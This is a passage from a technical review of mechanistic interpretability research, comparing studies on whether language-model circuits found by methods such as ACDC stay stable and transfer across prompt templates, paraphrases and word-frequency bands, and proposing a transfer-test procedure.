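For these two prompts, the researchers also ran each circuit on the other prompt. The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, so they share 164 edges. The table gives the probability difference between right and wrong verb forms:

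| What runs | "The senators like …" | "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| The prompt's own circuit | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.26 | −0.22 |

The "teachers" circuit kept most of the right preference on the "senators" prompt, but the "senators" circuit reversed the preference on the "teachers" prompt. This is one pair, chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often a circuit found on one prompt fails on another.

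Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can express a task in endlessly many templates. If so, a researcher who changes a model by editing a task circuit can't predict the effect on unfamiliar wording. The results also leave open the possibility that a few circuits might cover much of the task, if the circuits for many verb-agreement templates form only two groups. But nobody has a principled way to predict which group a new template will belong to.

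They also tested whether sparse models, in which most weights are zero, use one circuit for all templates. They used transformers for computer code that Gao and colleagues released in 2025, on tasks such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. As the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million, the average overlap between templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34, still below the 0.37 of a comparable dense model. Overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a similar amount, so the increase may only mean that sparser models reuse the same parts for more purposes.

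Franco and colleagues traced circuits for families of IOI prompts and found that a change in name order or minor wording was enough to change the circuit. Two circuits with the same heads and edges can also work differently, because the same head can receive different signals in different prompt families.

### Why paraphrasing looks mild in one study and drastic in another

The paraphrase test compared circuits averaged over whole data sets, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. This difference may explain much of the apparent conflict between an index of 0.799 under paraphrase and template groups that hardly overlap.

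Suppose edge P has an effect of 4 on template 1 and none on template 2, edge Q has the opposite pattern, and the threshold is 1:

| Prompts | Average for P | Average for Q | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 only | 4 | 0 | P |
| Template 2 only | 0 | 4 | Q |
| Half of each | 2 | 2 | P and Q |
| 60% template 1, 40% template 2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | P and Q |

The two mixed data sets give identical circuits (Jaccard index of 1), although circuits for single prompts from different templates do not overlap (index of 0). The averaged circuit is stable because it includes both mechanisms, which the model never uses together on one prompt.

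The studies also used different tasks. The paraphrase test covered IOI and the year task. It left out verb agreement, where Wu and colleagues found the clearest split, because those prompts were too simple to paraphrase. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers reworded the prompts. If the paraphrases kept the sentence structure, they would be a milder change than moving the noun that controls the verb. The circuits in the paraphrase test were also smaller. Most had fewer than 35 edges, compared with more than 700 in the verb example. A very small circuit may contain only a few edges near the output, which the model needs for every wording.

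The paraphrase result supports the claim that an average circuit can persist across some rewordings, but it doesn't show that the model handles each wording in the same way.

### Different circuits that do the same job

Even when circuits really differ in structure, the model may be doing the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by changing how common the words were while keeping the task fixed. In their copying task, a prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target.

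They drew the words from four frequency bands, based on how often each occurs in the training data, and added a mixed condition that follows natural frequencies. With three independent data sets for each of the five conditions and five Pythia models, they obtained 75 circuits. They used ACDC, and the whole procedure took about 736 GPU-hours. The accuracy columns below show how often the circuits produced the target:

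| Model | Jaccard, same condition | Jaccard, different conditions | Accuracy, same condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

The first two columns show that the frequency band has a small but statistically reliable effect on which edges ACDC selects. Most of the variation, however, occurs between data sets from the same band. If the proposed minimum of 0.8 were applied to new data sets instead of bootstrap samples, none of the models would have a stable circuit. Yet a circuit found on one data set worked almost as well on another from the same band. In Pythia-1.4B, this was true even though only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits for a band.

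Part of the high overlap in Pythia-70M is due to chance. Two random circuits that each contain a share *p* of all edges have an expected Jaccard index of about *p*/(2 − *p*). This chance level is 0.18 for Pythia-70M, where circuits contain about 31% of the edges, and 0.014 for Pythia-1.4B, where they contain 2.8%. Comparing raw indices across models or circuit sizes without this baseline can be misleading.

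The researchers then tested what the apparently specialised edges do. They started from the core, the edges that appear in all five conditions, and added the edges that appear in only one. In Pythia-1.4B, these extra edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 points on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point. The extra edges therefore help almost equally on all bands. They are also unstable, since only 1–2% of them recurred in all three data sets.

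The strict core alone recovered only 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions did much better, closing at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the full circuit in the four larger models. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the model has one mechanism, and that ACDC picks different edges from a set of workable alternatives. They call this phantom specialization.

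In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were 72% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this difference in transfer to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. A verb-agreement test is consistent with this explanation, because its circuits weren't systematically larger for rare words and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

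### Could the tests have detected a real difference?

Such a result could also mean that the tests are too weak to detect different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore built a task that involves two mechanisms. Each prompt begins with one of two cues. With the first, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word that followed it. With the second, it has to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

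They trained ten small transformers, of which seven learned both rules. In six of these, the rules depended on different parts. Removing the attention heads in three of the four layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLP blocks in those layers did the opposite. Only after this check did the researchers search for circuits:

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Transfer |
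|---|---|---|
| Same rule, another data set | 0.789 | Almost perfect |
| The other rule | 0.211 | 58% accuracy |

The accuracy test was a choice between the two rules' answers, so guessing would score 50%. The same procedure detected different mechanisms when they were known to exist, which makes the result for the copying task more credible. But the control is far simpler than a pretrained model, where two mechanisms may share many components, and the tests might not separate mechanisms that overlap.

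The researchers also took the residual stream at the last token of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted target at least 94% of the time, and the choice of bands made almost no difference. This is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it seems, because the best layers for the swap were mostly close to the output. At those layers, the answer must already be in a form that the final matrix can turn into logits, so a swap would succeed even if the model used different mechanisms for the two bands.

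A remaining limitation is that the circuits specify only which edges between components are kept. ACDC makes one decision per edge for all token positions, and a kept edge carries whatever the component writes on the current prompt. If the same head used different signals for rare and common words, as IOI heads do in different prompt families, the circuit could still transfer perfectly without revealing the difference.

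### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

The result of a transfer test also depends on which edges the researcher leaves intact. In edge-level scoring, only the selected edges carry their normal values. In source-level scoring, every component with at least one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges, including those not selected. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies have evaluated whole components.

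Suppose a head feeds three later components through edges that contribute 1, 2 and 2 to the score, and the circuit contains only the first edge. The circuit gets 1 of the 5 points under edge-level scoring, but all 5 under source-level scoring because the other two edges are still active.

The effect was large for the strict core of the copying circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, its accuracy was 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points. The strict core is an incomplete circuit, so these figures shouldn't be subtracted from the scores of other circuits. But they show how a researcher could conclude that a few edges explain the behaviour when most of the accuracy comes from rejected edges.

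Source-level scoring also makes circuits harder to tell apart. If two circuits have different edges but nearly the same components, the test runs almost the same subnetwork for both, so both will appear to transfer well. The source-level score is not always higher, since the restored edges can include harmful ones. In Miller and colleagues' test of the IOI circuit, keeping whole heads gave the lower score. A circuit that consists of particular edges should therefore be tested with only those edges kept.

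### Noise and non-identifiability

Larger samples reduce noise but may not identify a single circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* distinguishes instability from non-identifiability, in which even unlimited data would not determine a unique answer.

The either-or mechanism is the simplest example, since a circuit with only head P and a circuit with only head Q both reproduce the model's output on every prompt. ACDC deletes whichever head it tests first, because the second still provides the answer, and then keeps the second. The order of testing therefore determines which circuit it returns, even if the scores are exact.

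This example also shows why a high Jaccard index doesn't prove that a circuit is unique. If ACDC always tests P first, it will keep Q on every bootstrap sample, and the index will be 1. To find the alternative, the researcher has to change the testing order, or exclude Q from the search and see whether it finds another circuit that works.

A change in the circuit can thus have at least three causes, which call for different checks:

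| Cause | Effect of many more prompts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The circuits converge | Repeat the search with larger samples |
| Different mechanisms on different prompts | The average converges, but circuits for separate templates stay different | Test each template's circuit on the other templates |
| Several sufficient circuits | The choice remains arbitrary, even if it becomes stable | Search again without the selected edges |

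The causes can occur together, and low overlap alone doesn't distinguish them. For GPT-2 small, the Jaccard indices of the bootstrap circuits sometimes formed separate clusters. Either competing circuits or a few borderline edges could produce this pattern.

Small networks provide direct evidence of non-identifiability. In 2025, as Bayat Makou and colleagues recount, Méloux and colleagues enumerated the possible explanations of tiny networks trained on logical functions. They found many circuits that made no errors, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. Such a search is impossible in a language model, so the evidence there is indirect. In the Pythia models, when EAP-IG scored edges independently, those specific to one frequency band usually ranked close to the cutoff or below it, while those in the strict core ranked well above it. This fits the idea that ACDC was selecting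 among near-equivalents.

It doesn't show that the model contains several complete, independent pathways, because the edges outside one circuit may be able to replace parts of it without forming a working circuit of their own. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave the question open and note that answering it would require ablating several circuits together.

### A transfer test for a disputed case

The dispute is about whether different circuits reflect different mechanisms or are different descriptions of one mechanism. The studies are compatible because they changed different things. Rare and common words require the same copying operation, so one mechanism plausibly handles both. The verb-agreement test of Bayat Makou and colleagues also used a single sentence structure and changed only the frequency of the nouns, while Wu and colleagues changed the structure. Wu and colleagues' overlap matrices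 don't establish that the mechanisms differ, but the reversed preference on the "teachers" prompt suggests that they may.

To decide such a case, say for two verb-agreement templates, a researcher could combine the checks from these studies:

1. Draw at least three separate data sets for each template and find a circuit on each, using the same method and settings. Don't mix the templates, because a mixed circuit can contain both mechanisms.
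2. Confirm that each circuit works on new prompts from its own template. On the copying task, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of the larger models, and comparing failed circuits would settle nothing.
3. Compare circuits of similar size. A larger circuit may transfer better simply because it contains more of the model.
4. Run every circuit on new prompts from both templates, with edge-level scoring.
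5. Compare the loss on the other template with the loss on another data set from the same template, which measures the ordinary variation.
6. Add each template's specific edges to the edges that both share, and measure which template benefits.

Suppose the circuits for template 1 reproduce 90% of the model's answers on their original data and 89% on another data set from that template. If they reproduce 88% on template 2, and template 2's circuits do equally well on template 1, the structural difference has little effect on what the circuits can do. If they reproduce only 55%, and the edges specific to template 1 improve results only on template 1, the model probably uses different routes for the two templates. A result of 75% could mean that the templates share part of a mechanism, and the researcher would have to find out which edges account for the loss.

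Even when circuits transfer well in both directions, the same edges may carry different signals in each template. To test this, the researcher can swap activations between the templates at an intermediate layer, before the answer has formed. If the signal for "plural" from one template makes the model choose a plural verb in the other, the model uses that signal in a compatible way in both. If the swap fails although the circuits transfer, the model uses the same connections for both templates but encodes the information differently.
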